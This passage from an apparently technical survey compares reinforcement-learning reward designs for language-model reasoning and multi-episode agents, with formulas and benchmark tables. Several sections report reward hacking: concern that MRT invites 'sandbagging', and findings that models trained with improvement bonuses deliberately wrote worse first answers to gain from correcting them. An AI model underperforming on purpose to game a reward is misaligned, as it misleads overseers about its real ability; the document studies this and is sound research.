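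The last two rows concern regret. With only two stopping points, minimizing regret favors the direct opening, even though the horizon covers the whole trace, because the answer after the first block also counts. If the trace has a third block that leaves accuracy unchanged, the exploratory opening has longer to make up its early loss and ends with lower regret.

Another way to avoid penalizing exploration is to measure progress by the probability that the model eventually succeeds if it goes on reasoning. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses this probability to analyze progress token by token. Its increments also add up to the outcome minus a baseline set by the prompt. But the chance of eventual success is already 0.7 after the exploratory block, compared with 0.5 after the direct one. If the model sometimes opens with one block and sometimes with the other, its initial chance of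 success lies between these values, so progress is positive for the exploratory block and negative for the direct one. Qu and colleagues describe their bonus as a change in the likelihood of eventual success, but in their experiments they measure it with forced answers. Measuring eventual success would require finishing the reasoning many times from every point, which takes far more compute.

*MAGE*, which rewards improvement from one full episode to the next, instead credits earlier episodes with a discounted share of later improvements. Under that rule, the exploratory block would get −0.1 + 0.6γ and the direct block 0.2 + 0.1γ, so exploring would earn more reward if γ were above 0.6.

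### Two versions of the training

Qu and colleagues built one version of MRT on STaR, in which a model learns by imitating its own successful outputs. The model writes a full trace for each problem, and the software divides the trace into blocks and estimates the accuracy after each one. It then finds where total progress is highest, which by the telescoping sum is also where accuracy is highest. If the model answers correctly from that point, the software saves the trace up to there and the answer, and discards the rest. The model trains on the saved examples, and the process repeats.

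This rule would keep both blocks of the exploratory trace, including the one that lowered accuracy, and remove only the reasoning after the peak. The published pseudocode is stricter, since it picks the block with the largest single gain and requires progress to be positive. If every block must make positive progress, the pseudocode would discard the exploratory trace.

The reinforcement learning version uses GRPO and works on one cut at a time:

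1. A recent copy of the model begins a trace and stops after a random number of blocks.
2. From that point, the current model writes several continuations, each ending in an answer.
3. The model also answers several times at once from the same point, which gives the accuracy at the cut.
4. Each continuation earns its outcome reward plus α times its progress, and GRPO updates the model.

Here progress covers everything after the cut, because Qu and colleagues add the bonus at the end of the whole trace rather than block by block. They regard the two as equivalent in theory apart from extra noise, but the choice changes the horizon. If $r$ is the outcome of a continuation and $p$ the accuracy at the cut, the reward is

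$$r + \alpha\,(r - p) = (1+\alpha)\,r - \alpha\,p$$

The continuation cannot change $p$, so $p$ is only a baseline, like the first attempt's score in SCoRe's bonus. On average, the model therefore trains on the outcome alone. If the cut is at the start of the exploratory trace, both blocks share a positive bonus averaging 0.5, and nothing penalizes the first block for lowering accuracy.

The version that produced the main results therefore seems to have a longer horizon than the formal objective. It may still work better than ordinary GRPO because all the continuations in a group start from the same partial trace, so differences in reward come only from what follows it. MM-ReCoder's shared first attempts isolated the effect of a revision in a similar way.

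### What MRT gained

Qu and colleagues trained two small reasoning models with a limit of 16,000 tokens. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already been through one round of reinforcement learning, on 919 problems from past AIME contests, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a more varied set of 4,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with 20 answers per problem.

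| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 55.0 (+0.5) | 46.0 (+1.1) |
| MRT | 55.9 (+1.4) | 47.1 (+2.2) |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 50.8 (−3.7) | not tested |

The "2-3x" performance gain claimed in the paper is a ratio of improvements. MRT improved one model by 1.4 points, compared with 0.5 for GRPO, and the other by 2.2 points, compared with 1.1. MRT's absolute advantage is therefore 0.9 points for one model and 1.1 for the other. For DeepScaleR, nearly all of the advantage comes from AMC 2023 and the small AIME 2024 test. On MinervaMATH, MRT scored half a point lower than GRPO. Qu and colleagues point out that both models had already learned from reinforcement learning, directly or through distillation, which leaves less room for improvement.

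The researchers measured token efficiency by taking majority votes over increasing numbers of responses and counting all the tokens. MRT matched the accuracy of the untrained R1-Distill model with about a fifth of the tokens on AIME 2024 and a quarter on MATH500. Its advantage over GRPO was smaller, at 1.2 to 1.6 times. Shorter responses explain only part of MRT's advantage, since responses stayed around 5,000 tokens under both methods during training on the AIME problems and were only slightly shorter with MRT. MRT's individual answers are also better, so a vote needs fewer of them to reach a given accuracy.

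The length penalty shortened responses much more than MRT did, but it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Such a penalty discourages useful and pointless detours alike. The comparison shows that MRT does more than favor short answers, although it tests only one penalty on one model.

In a second setting, the blocks more closely resembled the attempts in earlier sections. Llama models wrote a solution, looked for the first point where they had to correct it, and rewrote it from there. The models could hardly do this at first, so Qu and colleagues began with supervised training on examples built from a search over partial solutions. After that, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the STaR version used tokens more efficiently than one trained with RISE, which revises whole answers without looking for the faulty step. With the reinforcement learning version, a 3-billion-parameter model needed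 1.6 times fewer tokens than with GRPO.

### SHAPE and the risk of rewarding a recovery

Ai and colleagues reran the comparison for *SHAPE*, with different training problems and a third model. Each entry gives average accuracy over the same five benchmarks and average tokens per response.

| Training | R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.1, 6,111 | 55.6, 5,416 | 74.4, 9,650 |
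| MRT | 51.9, 4,632 | 57.1, 4,238 | 74.2, 8,295 |
| SHAPE | 54.7, 4,165 | 59.4, 3,765 | 77.5, 7,404 |

MRT was 1.5 points more accurate than GRPO on one of the three models and 0.2 points less accurate on the other two. It used 14% to 24% fewer tokens on all three. A rival method's developers ran these tests and may have taken less care with MRT than with their own method. Still, MRT's token savings have held up better than its accuracy gains.

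Ai and colleagues criticize MRT for comparing each block's starting accuracy with the final outcome, without checking whether the block itself helped. They warn of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately lowers its accuracy so as to collect a larger bonus for recovering. Whether that would pay depends on credit assignment. If training gave early blocks credit for the bonuses of later ones, a drop would indeed raise the total. The bonuses in this form do not telescope, although Ai and colleagues state that they do. With outcome $r$ and $k$ blocks, they sum to

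$$(r - p_0) + (r - p_1) + \dots + (r - p_{k-1}) = k\,r - (p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_{k-1})$$

so lower accuracy along the way means a larger sum. But in the formula that Ai and colleagues give for MRT, each block receives only its own bonus, and the accuracy at its start is again a baseline that the block cannot change. The block that caused the drop gains nothing from the larger bonus that follows.

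As evidence, they tracked how often accuracy fell from one block to the next. Late in training, this frequency rose sharply several times under MRT but declined steadily under SHAPE. The increases are consistent with MRT's lack of a direct penalty for drops, but they do not show that the model was lowering its accuracy to earn more reward. Some of the drops may have been useful exploration like that in the example.

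SHAPE does penalize a drop directly. The credit for block $j$ is

$$r + \alpha\,(\gamma_j\, p_j - p_{j-1})$$

where $\gamma_j$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the block gets longer. A long block that leaves accuracy at 0.8 then loses 0.08 before multiplication by α, while one that leaves it at 0.1 loses only 0.01. The model can afford to think at length while it has no good answer, but pays more for going on once it has one. When Ai and colleagues let $\gamma_j$ fall as low as 0.7, the model began to cut its reasoning short instead of solving the problem.

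The formula comes from *potential-based shaping*, a classic result showing that such differences can speed up learning without changing the best policy. That guarantee relies on the bonuses telescoping, so each action must receive credit for later bonuses as well as its own. SHAPE gives a block only its own bonus, so the horizon is one block. Forced answers are limited to 16 tokens, so a block that brings the model within a few steps of the solution may still show no progress.

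SHAPE's better results do not show whether a short horizon helps, because the method also chooses where to divide the trace, penalizes length, and gives more credit to tokens the model was uncertain about. With α at 0.3, the outcome reward also still has most of the weight.

### Training for a good answer at any budget

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train directly on accuracy at several stopping points. They want a model that gives the best answer it can whenever someone interrupts it, which would let a busy service cut responses short. Their method, AnytimeReasoner, stops each trace after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and makes the model answer. If $P_b$ is the weight of budget $b$ and $r_b$ the accuracy of the answer there, the objective is

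$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_b P_b\, r_b\right]$$

With equal weights, this amounts to minimizing regret at those four points. Each token receives credit for the answers at every later budget, so the horizon extends to the end of the trace. Qi and colleagues call MRT greedy because its bonus covers only the next block. This is true of MRT's formal objective, but not of a bonus added at the end of the trace.

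They also tested weights proportional to the budget, which make later answers count more. In the two-block example, the direct opening scores higher under equal weights (0.45 to 0.40), but the exploratory one scores higher under these weights (0.50 to 0.47). By choosing the weights, a developer can set how much early accuracy to give up for a better final answer.

Qi and colleagues justify the objective as a lower bound on final accuracy. This assumes that the model always extracts the best answer from its reasoning so far, so that further reasoning can't lower its accuracy. But raising a lower bound doesn't necessarily raise final accuracy. With equal weights, the direct opening scores higher on the objective but reaches a lower final accuracy. Accuracy also sometimes fell in the long traces in Qu and colleagues' study, which suggests that real models don't extract answers that well.

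In experiments with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AnytimeReasoner beat GRPO at every budget. A version that put all the weight on the longest budget also beat GRPO at every budget, so part of the gain came from other changes, including training the model separately to answer from unfinished reasoning and using the scores at earlier budgets to make the baseline less noisy. Changing only the reward for the reasoning still improved accuracy, both on average across the budgets and at the longest one, and made the reasoning shorter. Two kinds of length penalty also shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy.

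AnytimeReasoner reached 32.7% on AIME 2024, compared with the 30.3% that Qu and colleagues reported for MRT from the same starting model. But AnytimeReasoner trained on about ten times as many problems, so the difference is weak evidence that its reward is better.

### e3: the token budget as a horizon

The length limit in training also acts as a horizon. A response that runs past the limit counts as a failure, so training discourages reasoning that would have led to a correct answer a little later. But Qu and colleagues found that a shorter limit can make reasoning more efficient. DeepScaleR was trained first with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then with a limit of 16,000, and the model from the first stage had lower regret than the later one at nearly every budget. Qu and colleagues argue that raising the limit in stages encourages progress without an explicit reward for it.

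Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, turned this observation into a training method that uses only outcome rewards. They first compared fixed token limits for training on easy mathematics problems. The model trained with 4,000 tokens did best when tested at that length, but it learned to stop early. The model trained with 16,000 did worse when tested at 16,000 than the one trained with 8,000. They attribute this to noise, because credit for a very long response has to be assigned from a single outcome. The longest horizon was therefore not the best in practice, as with Kevin, where a strong discount worked best over a long series of kernels.

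To fix this, they raised the difficulty and the token limit together, training Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems with 8,000 tokens and then on medium and hard ones with 16,000. As a rule of thumb, each stage uses the smallest limit at which doubling the tokens would raise the current model's accuracy by no more than a fifth. Most responses then have room to finish, and an extra round of checking can still help.

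Setlur and colleagues use a simple probability model to explain why longer reasoning can help. Suppose each guess fails with probability $p$, the guesses are independent, and the language model always recognizes a correct one. The chance that all $k$ guesses fail is then $p^k$. At $p = 0.8$, a single guess is correct 20% of the time, and at least one of five is correct 67% of the time. Training can lower $p$ by improving the guesses, or raise $k$ by making the language model keep guessing. Raising $k$ helps only if the language model can check its answers more reliably than it can find them.

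They tested this condition with Llama-3.2-3B. In Countdown, where the model can easily check whether an equation reaches the target, training with larger limits produced longer responses and better results. When multiplying large numbers, the model rarely checked its work, and the benefit of larger limits soon leveled off. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples with intermediate checks, reinforcement learning lengthened its responses on multiplication too.

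In GRPO, the updates from failed responses push the model to continue. They make every token of a failed response less likely, including the one that ends it, and some of that probability moves to tokens that begin another check or attempt. When Setlur and colleagues removed these updates, the number of attempts and the length of responses stopped growing in Countdown, and the model's choices became less varied.

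The full method raised accuracy from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025, another competition. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 tries rose less, from 65.2% to 67.2% on AIME and from 54.9% to 56.1% on HMMT. Much of the improvement on AIME therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the original model could already solve occasionally.

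Setlur and colleagues call what the language model learns *in-context exploration*, but their simple model treats its guesses as independent. This explains why a language model would make more attempts before answering, but not why it would make an early attempt more informative for a later one. An outcome reward over the whole trace allows it to learn that too, because the reward never penalizes an early block for lowering the accuracy of an immediate answer. Setlur and colleagues also suggest that their staged limits could be rewritten as progress rewards on short segments, but they did not train a model that way for comparison.

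## Several full episodes in one environment

An agent that plays a game or uses a website gets a response to every action and can start over when it fails, whereas a block of reasoning ends without external feedback on whether it helped. In the schemes closest to RL², the agent plays a task to the end, the environment resets, and the agent tries again with a record of its earlier runs in the context window.

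### LaMer: one discount for moves, another for episodes

In LaMer, the method of Jiang and colleagues, a trial has up to three episodes and stops at the first success. After a failed episode, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. The environment then restarts from the same initial state. The credit for move $t$ of episode $n$ has two parts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)} \qquad\text{where}\qquad g_t^{(n)} = \sum_{l \ge t} \gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,l-t}\, r_l^{(n)}$$

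Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from move $t$ to the end of the current episode, with a discount for each further move. The sum adds the return of every later episode, multiplied by the cross-attempt discount once for each episode in between.

A win earns 10. Leaving aside the discount within episodes, if the agent loses twice and then wins, the moves in the third episode get a credit of 10, those in the second 6, and those in the first 3.6. All moves in a lost game get the same credit for a later win, because the discount within episodes does not apply to the rest of the lost game. As in the method of Bensal and colleagues, training reinforces the reflections according to the reward that follows them, but here it also trains the moves.

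Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with its extended reasoning turned off, in four environments. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck. In MineSweeper, the player must open every safe cell on a 36-cell board with three hidden mines. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. ALFWorld is a simulated house, described in text, where the agent does chores such as heating an object and putting it away.

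For each task in a training step, LaMer ran eight trials of up to three episodes, while the ordinary methods ran 24 independent episodes. The strongest ordinary method was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares moves made from the same state. LaMer also trained with GiGPO. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Environment | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
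|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

The ordinary agent gained almost nothing from extra attempts. On MineSweeper, its second attempt solved about 6% of the boards it had lost the first time, while LaMer's solved 40%. The rates were 5% and 52% on WebShop, and 3% and 17% on Sokoban.

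Part of this gap comes from the test setup, in which the GiGPO agent could not see its earlier attempts. Giving it the same kind of memory as LaMer raised its success rate within three attempts to 60.4% on MineSweeper and 47.9% on Sokoban but lowered it to 74.0% on WebShop. LaMer still led by 14.0, 8.0 and 15.1 points, respectively.

### LaMer's weaker first attempts

LaMer's first attempts succeeded less often than GiGPO's, by 7.9 points on MineSweeper and 5.6 points on WebShop. This may be because LaMer got only a third as much practice at first attempts. To equalize the training data, the researchers gave each method 24 episodes, but only eight of LaMer's were first attempts, while all of GiGPO's were. An agent that gave up early success to gather information would produce the same pattern, but the difference in practice is a simpler explanation.

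The deficit also disappeared when Jiang and colleagues trained a different base model, Llama-3.1-8B. LaMer's first attempts scored higher than GiGPO's on both games tested, with 47.7% against 39.1% on MineSweeper and 17.6% against 5.9% on Sokoban.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes LaMer as learning to explore strategically in early episodes and use the results in later ones. The evidence for strategic exploration is weak. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's sequences of moves varied more than the ordinarily trained agent's and less than the untrained model's, but an agent can vary its moves without choosing informative ones. In MineSweeper, losing a game reveals a mine, so the agent can learn from failure without trying to explore. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible from the start, so a better second attempt must come from better planning.

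The reflections are not always sound either. In one example in the paper, the reason given for opening a MineSweeper cell is that it is not next to any open cell, but the same reflection then describes it as next to one.

### How much credit and memory LaMer needs

A longer horizon did not always help. Success within three attempts was highest with a moderate cross-attempt discount, such as 0.6, on Sokoban and WebShop, and with a higher one, such as 0.9, on MineSweeper. Hidden information alone does not explain the difference, because WebShop, like MineSweeper, hides most of what the agent needs to know.

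By default, the agent can read both its earlier moves and its reflections. The researchers also trained agents that could read only one of the two. The table gives success within three attempts.

| Memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier moves only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Agents did best in all three environments when their memory held only reflections, perhaps because a short plan is easier to follow than a long record. On Sokoban, the agent that saw only its earlier moves did worse than the ordinary agent with no memory. Training on several episodes therefore didn't guarantee an improvement, and the form of the memory also mattered.

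LaMer also did better than the ordinary agent on harder versions of the games. It led by about 10 points with the most boxes tested in Sokoban and by about 5 points with the most mines tested in MineSweeper. In ALFWorld, Jiang and colleagues left two kinds of chore out of training. LaMer completed 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary agent, and 50.2% of the tasks that involved two objects, compared with 36.0%.

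Training took about twice as long. The software can run 24 independent episodes at once, but the second episode of a trial cannot begin until the first has ended.

Tests by another group are less favorable to LaMer. In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with LaMer and with GRPO. LaMer did better on ALFWorld (82.3% against 77.3%) and Sokoban (14.3% against 11.2%) but worse on WebShop (61.7% against 66.9%) and MineSweeper (33.3% against 39.3%). The original LaMer paper gives first-attempt results for three of these environments, and there too LaMer was ahead of GiGPO on Sokoban but behind it on WebShop and MineSweeper. The *RetroAgent* comparison gives one success rate per environment, so it does not show whether further attempts would have made up the difference.

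Zhang and colleagues' method beat LaMer in all four environments, even though it doesn't reward an episode for results in the next one. It rewards the agent for improving on the success rate it had previously reached on a task, and it retrieves written lessons from earlier tasks.

### ORBIT: counting wins, and testing on new games

LaMer's tests used the same kinds of task as its training, apart from the held-out chores. Lin and colleagues instead trained one agent on five games and tested it on two others. Their method, ORBIT, keeps the full transcript of earlier episodes in the context window and adds no separate reflection step. A system prompt tells the model that the task stays the same across episodes and that it should use what it has found out.

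The trial continues after a win, and the reward is the number of episodes won, from 0 to 3. GRPO gives every token in the trial the same advantage, so the horizon covers all three episodes without a discount. Lin and colleagues ignored the partial scores that some games offer, to keep the agent from exploiting them and to stop games with large scores from dominating training.

The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a simplified blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed hidden tendencies. One test game was a maze in which the agent sees only the four neighboring cells and has nine moves. The other was Mastermind, with three guesses at a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. There are 120 such codes, so three guesses are rarely enough. An agent that remembers the feedback from earlier episodes has nine guesses over three episodes.

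The table shows how often Qwen3-8B succeeded in the third episode. Ordinary training used the same five games but rewarded single episodes.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

On the maze, ordinary training accounted for most of the improvement. On Mastermind, it left the agent slightly worse than the untrained model, while ORBIT more than doubled the success rate. On both games, the ORBIT agent improved with each episode, while the ordinarily trained agent soon leveled off or declined.

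As evidence of exploration, Lin and colleagues counted the new states that agents visited after a failure. After losing the first episode, the ORBIT agent reached 4.69 new states in the second, compared with 4.11 for the ordinarily trained agent and 1.64 for the untrained model. Most of this increase therefore also came from ordinary training. The counts show that the agent tried something different after failing, but not that it used the first episode to gather information.

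Among models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the larger ones gained most in the third episode and little in the first, where the largest sometimes did worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may spend the first episode gathering information. However, they compared the saved version of each model that did best in the third episode of the test games, which raises the third-episode scores and gives no weight to the first. On average over the two games, the 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

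Lin and colleagues stopped at three episodes per trial because the base models can read only about 32,000 tokens. A trial that exceeded this token limit received no reward, even if the agent had already won.

### MAGE, and what an early win is worth

*MAGE* rewards the agent for improving from one episode to the next. If $r_n$ is the score in episode $n$ and $r_0 = 0$, the reward for that episode is

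$$R_n = r_n - r_{n-1}$$

These rewards telescope, like the progress rewards in a reasoning trace, so they add up to the final episode's score over the whole trial. The paper therefore presents that score as the objective and states that training gives the agent no incentive to score well in the first two of three episodes. That would make MAGE a version of E-RL².

But MAGE also uses a cross-attempt discount of 0.6, and discounted rewards no longer telescope. If the discount works as in LaMer, the first episode's credit is

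$$r_1 + 0.6\,(r_2 - r_1) + 0.36\,(r_3 - r_2) = 0.4\,r_1 + 0.24\,r_2 + 0.36\,r_3$$

The first episode's own score then has the largest weight of the three. The formula printed in the paper differs slightly from LaMer's and counts the third episode's improvement twice. Taken literally, it gives the three episodes weights of 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72, so the final episode would matter most. This may be a notation error, since the paper describes the formula as inspired by LaMer.

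The table shows how much credit the first episode's moves receive under each rule, depending on when the agent first wins. It assumes three episodes, a reward of 1 for a win, no discount within episodes, and an agent that can repeat a win once it has found one.

| Rule | First win in episode 1 | First win in episode 2 | First win in episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LaMer, discount 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
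| ORBIT | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MAGE, discount 0.6 as in LaMer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| MAGE without a discount | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules are more alike than their descriptions suggest. LaMer and discounted MAGE give the same credit, because an agent that can repeat a win improves only once. ORBIT's credits are nearly proportional to theirs, since a delay of one episode reduces the credit by a third under ORBIT and by 40% under the other two. Only undiscounted MAGE lets the agent lose the first episode without losing credit.

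The two rules would differ more in longer trials. With ten episodes, a first win in the second episode would get 90% as much credit as one in the first under ORBIT's count, but still 60% under LaMer's discount. As in the earlier programming example, the size of the discount can change what an agent learns to do first.

MAGE's subtraction of the previous episode's score may matter more for later episodes. As in SCoRe's bonus, the previous score serves only as a baseline. An agent that repeats its last win gets no reward for it, so training can concentrate on episodes where the score changed.

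### Playing against different opponents

In *MAGE*, the hidden part of the task can be how an opponent plays. The agent plays three games against the same opponent in either Tic-Tac-Toe or Kuhn Poker, a poker game with a three-card deck. Some Tic-Tac-Toe opponents search for good moves, some follow favorite patterns, and some play at random. The poker opponents range from cautious to aggressive.

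Training compares each game only with other games against the same type of opponent. Otherwise, an agent that happened to face an opponent making random moves would seem to have played well. When the researchers mixed opponent types within a comparison group, success at Tic-Tac-Toe fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

The table shows the main results for Qwen3-4B, this time with extended reasoning turned on.

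| Training | Kuhn Poker | Tic-Tac-Toe | ALFWorld | Sokoban | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 65.6% | 41.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% | 79.7% |
| LaMer | 59.4% | 60.2% | 89.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| MAGE | 65.6% | 67.2% | 91.4% | 77.3% | 100% |

Both methods that train on several episodes did far better than GiGPO at Tic-Tac-Toe, where the agent can learn how its opponent plays. In Kuhn Poker, GiGPO already reached what the researchers consider the highest possible score. LaMer scored below GiGPO on Sokoban and WebShop, contrary to the original experiments, but a rival method's developers ran this comparison.

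The paper counts a task as solved if the agent has succeeded in any episode so far, so the success rate can never fall from one episode to the next. On Sokoban it rises from 40.6% in the first episode to 77.3%, which the paper highlights as a slow start and a strong finish. This rise shows that the agent solved some new tasks after the first episode, but not that it played better in each later episode or that weak first episodes helped.

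In a separate test, the researchers changed only the reward. With MAGE's reward, success on WebShop reached 100%. When the reward was instead each episode's full score, with discounted credit passed back as in LaMer, success rose by only about 0.8 points over a trial. In ALFWorld, the two rewards led to similar final success rates, 91.4% and 89.8%.

### MR-Search: repeating a search without feedback

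*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. In its method, MR-Search, an episode is a series of searches that ends in an answer. The agent is then prompted to reflect and try again, with its earlier searches and answers still in context.

The agent must correct itself without any feedback on whether an answer was right. But a second search, unlike a second attempt at a math problem, can find facts that the first missed.

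During training, every answer earns a reward for being correct. The software runs a group of trials on each question and compares answers given at the same point in the trial. If $\tilde{r}_m$ is the score of answer $m$ minus the average score of the other trials' answers at that point, the advantage for episode $n$ is

$$A_n = \tilde{r}_n + \gamma\,\tilde{r}_{n+1} + \gamma^2\,\tilde{r}_{n+2} + \dots$$

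Xiao and colleagues set γ to 1, so the first episode gets full credit for every later answer, as in ORBIT. They also tested a version with γ at 0, which credits each episode only for its own answer, and one that follows E-RL² by giving no reward for answers in the first two episodes. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks and its accuracy on ASearcher, a dataset that needs longer searches. Search-R1 is an ordinary method that trains on single episodes.

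| Training | Seven benchmarks | ASearcher |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.1% | 36.9% |
| MR-Search, γ = 0 | 43.8% | not reported |
| MR-Search, γ = 1 | 46.0% | 41.3% |
| MR-Search, first two episodes unrewarded | 44.2% | 43.2% |

MR-Search's headline improvement over Search-R1 is 9.2% in relative terms, or 3.9 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the relative improvement is 19.3%, or 6.7 points. In this comparison, MR-Search had several episodes per question, while Search-R1 had one. When the researchers prompted Search-R1 to reflect and search again, it improved only slightly.

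The comparison between γ = 0 and γ = 1 changes only the credit for later answers, so it comes close to the controlled test that the work on programming lacked. Full credit (γ = 1) gave higher accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 2.2 points on average.

This is some of the best evidence that a longer horizon helps, but it does not show that early searches became more informative. If the agent answers correctly in the first episode and keeps that answer, full credit rewards the first episode again for every repetition, so training also reinforces correct first answers more strongly.

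The version with unrewarded early episodes gives a more direct comparison of the two original objectives, RL² and E-RL². Leaving the first two answers unrewarded lowered accuracy on all seven ordinary benchmarks and raised it by 1.9 points on ASearcher. Many of the ordinary questions need only a few searches, so there is less to gain from unrewarded exploration. Xiao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

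The growing transcript is a problem here too. Keeping only the most recent episode in context shortened the transcript but lowered the average on the seven benchmarks from 46.0% to 44.5%.

### Better exploration or better use of experience

An agent trained over several episodes might improve because it gathers more useful information or because it makes better use of the information it has. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by switching agents partway through a series of ten related tasks that share a hidden rule. In one such series, each task is to find a number between 1 and 1,000 from hints of "higher" or "lower", and the answer is always one of the same few numbers. An agent that notices the repetition can try those numbers first.

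Three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often failed to notice and began each game from the middle of the range. Mittal and colleagues used GRPO to train one copy of Qwen3-8B on the total reward over all ten tasks and another on single tasks. The copy trained on all ten tasks earned 39% more reward on average over six environments. It also had a 26% advantage when the hidden rule was changed to one it had not seen in training.

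In the switching experiment, one agent played the first few number games and another continued from its transcript. Changing only the first agent shows how useful each agent's early games were, and changing only the second shows how well each agent used a given transcript. The table gives the advantage of the agent trained on whole series, as a percentage of the reward after the switch. Each range covers the results with either agent in the unchanged role.

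| Games before the switch | More useful early games | Better use of the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7–4.4% | 25.3–30.1% |
| 4 | 2.5–14.2% | 16.4–29.5% |
| 6 | 2.9–16.9% | 13.0–28.5% |
| 8 | 11.6–17.4% | 16.3–22.7% |

Most of the advantage came from using experience better. Little else could contribute in this game, because every game the agent solves reveals one of the recurring numbers. Some of the advantage in the first column may come from the agent solving more games. In other environments, the share that came from using experience better varied. Mittal and colleagues leave open how rewarding only the last task would change that share.

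*Look Before You Leap* (2026) instead tests agents that explore an environment before starting a task. Agents trained only to complete tasks gained little from exploring first, and some did worse with it. Agents trained to explore, with or without task training, benefited in all three environments and with both base models. This agrees with Norman and Clune's finding that exploration can need its own reward.

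*Meta-TTL* (2026) shows that an agent can also improve from one episode to the next while its weights stay fixed. A second model rewrites the agent's context after each episode, and training adjusts only the instructions that guide this second model. The method outscored the alternatives on text adventures and web tasks. One of the learned instructions was to "select one primary experiment for the next episode", so here training did produce an explicit plan to explore.

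## First attempts made worse to gain from correcting them

LaMer's first attempts succeeded less often than an ordinarily trained agent's in two environments, probably because LaMer got less practice at first attempts. Rewarding improvement between two answers can also lower first-attempt success, because a model can increase the improvement by making its first answer worse.

Tang and colleagues measured this most clearly, in their work on programs that redraw charts. In one version of the training, the reward was the second chart's score, plus a fixed bonus of 0.1 if that score beat the first. The bonus lowered the share of first programs that ran from 91.8% to 64.5%, and the average first score from 81.8 to 66.7. The second charts scored about the same, 84.3 with the bonus and 83.9 without it.

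This model was the best self-corrector in the comparison, judged by the change between attempts. It gained 17.6 points from revision, improved 87.5% of its charts and almost never copied its first program. A large gain between attempts is therefore poor evidence of skill unless the final score also rises.

Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, found the same exploit in an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model writes a first answer, a special marker and a second answer in one response. Two correct answers earned a reward of 0.75, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earned 1. After about 200 training steps, the model began getting the first answer wrong on purpose. In one example, its reasoning was correct, but it stated a wrong answer and then trivially corrected it after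 the marker. Training became unstable, and the model's reasoning eventually got worse overall.

### Why SCoRe's penalty failed on small models

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* tests SCoRe on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters before proposing its own method, CoCoS. SCoRe's first stage rewards the second answer and penalizes any drift in the first. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the penalty term grew uncontrollably and the reward fell to zero.

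The researchers attribute the problem to the model copying its first answer. When Qwen's second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases. The figure was 99% for Llama-3.2-1B, but only 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the models SCoRe's developers had used. If the two programs are nearly identical, an update that changes the second also changes the first. The reward then pushes the program away from the base model's version while the penalty pulls it back.

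To test this explanation, they fine-tuned Qwen on pairs that combined its own first answers with second answers from Gemini. The resulting model revised its programs, and SCoRe's first stage no longer collapsed, even at the full penalty weight of 0.25. But the researchers had deliberately overfitted this model to MBPP, the benchmark they trained on, so it may also have had more correct answers to reinforce. Removing the penalty also prevented the collapse in Qwen, but Llama collapsed even without it. The researchers suspect that a pass-or-fail reward gives such a weak model too little to learn from.

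### The CoCoS reward

CoCoS drops the penalty and changes the reward. For two attempts, the reward is

$$R = g\,r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) = r_2 - (1-g)\,r_1$$

where each $r$ is the share of unit tests that the program passes. The paper calls $g$ a discount factor, although it sets the weight of an earlier reward instead of a later one. Unlike SCoRe's bonus, $R$ applies to the tokens of both programs.

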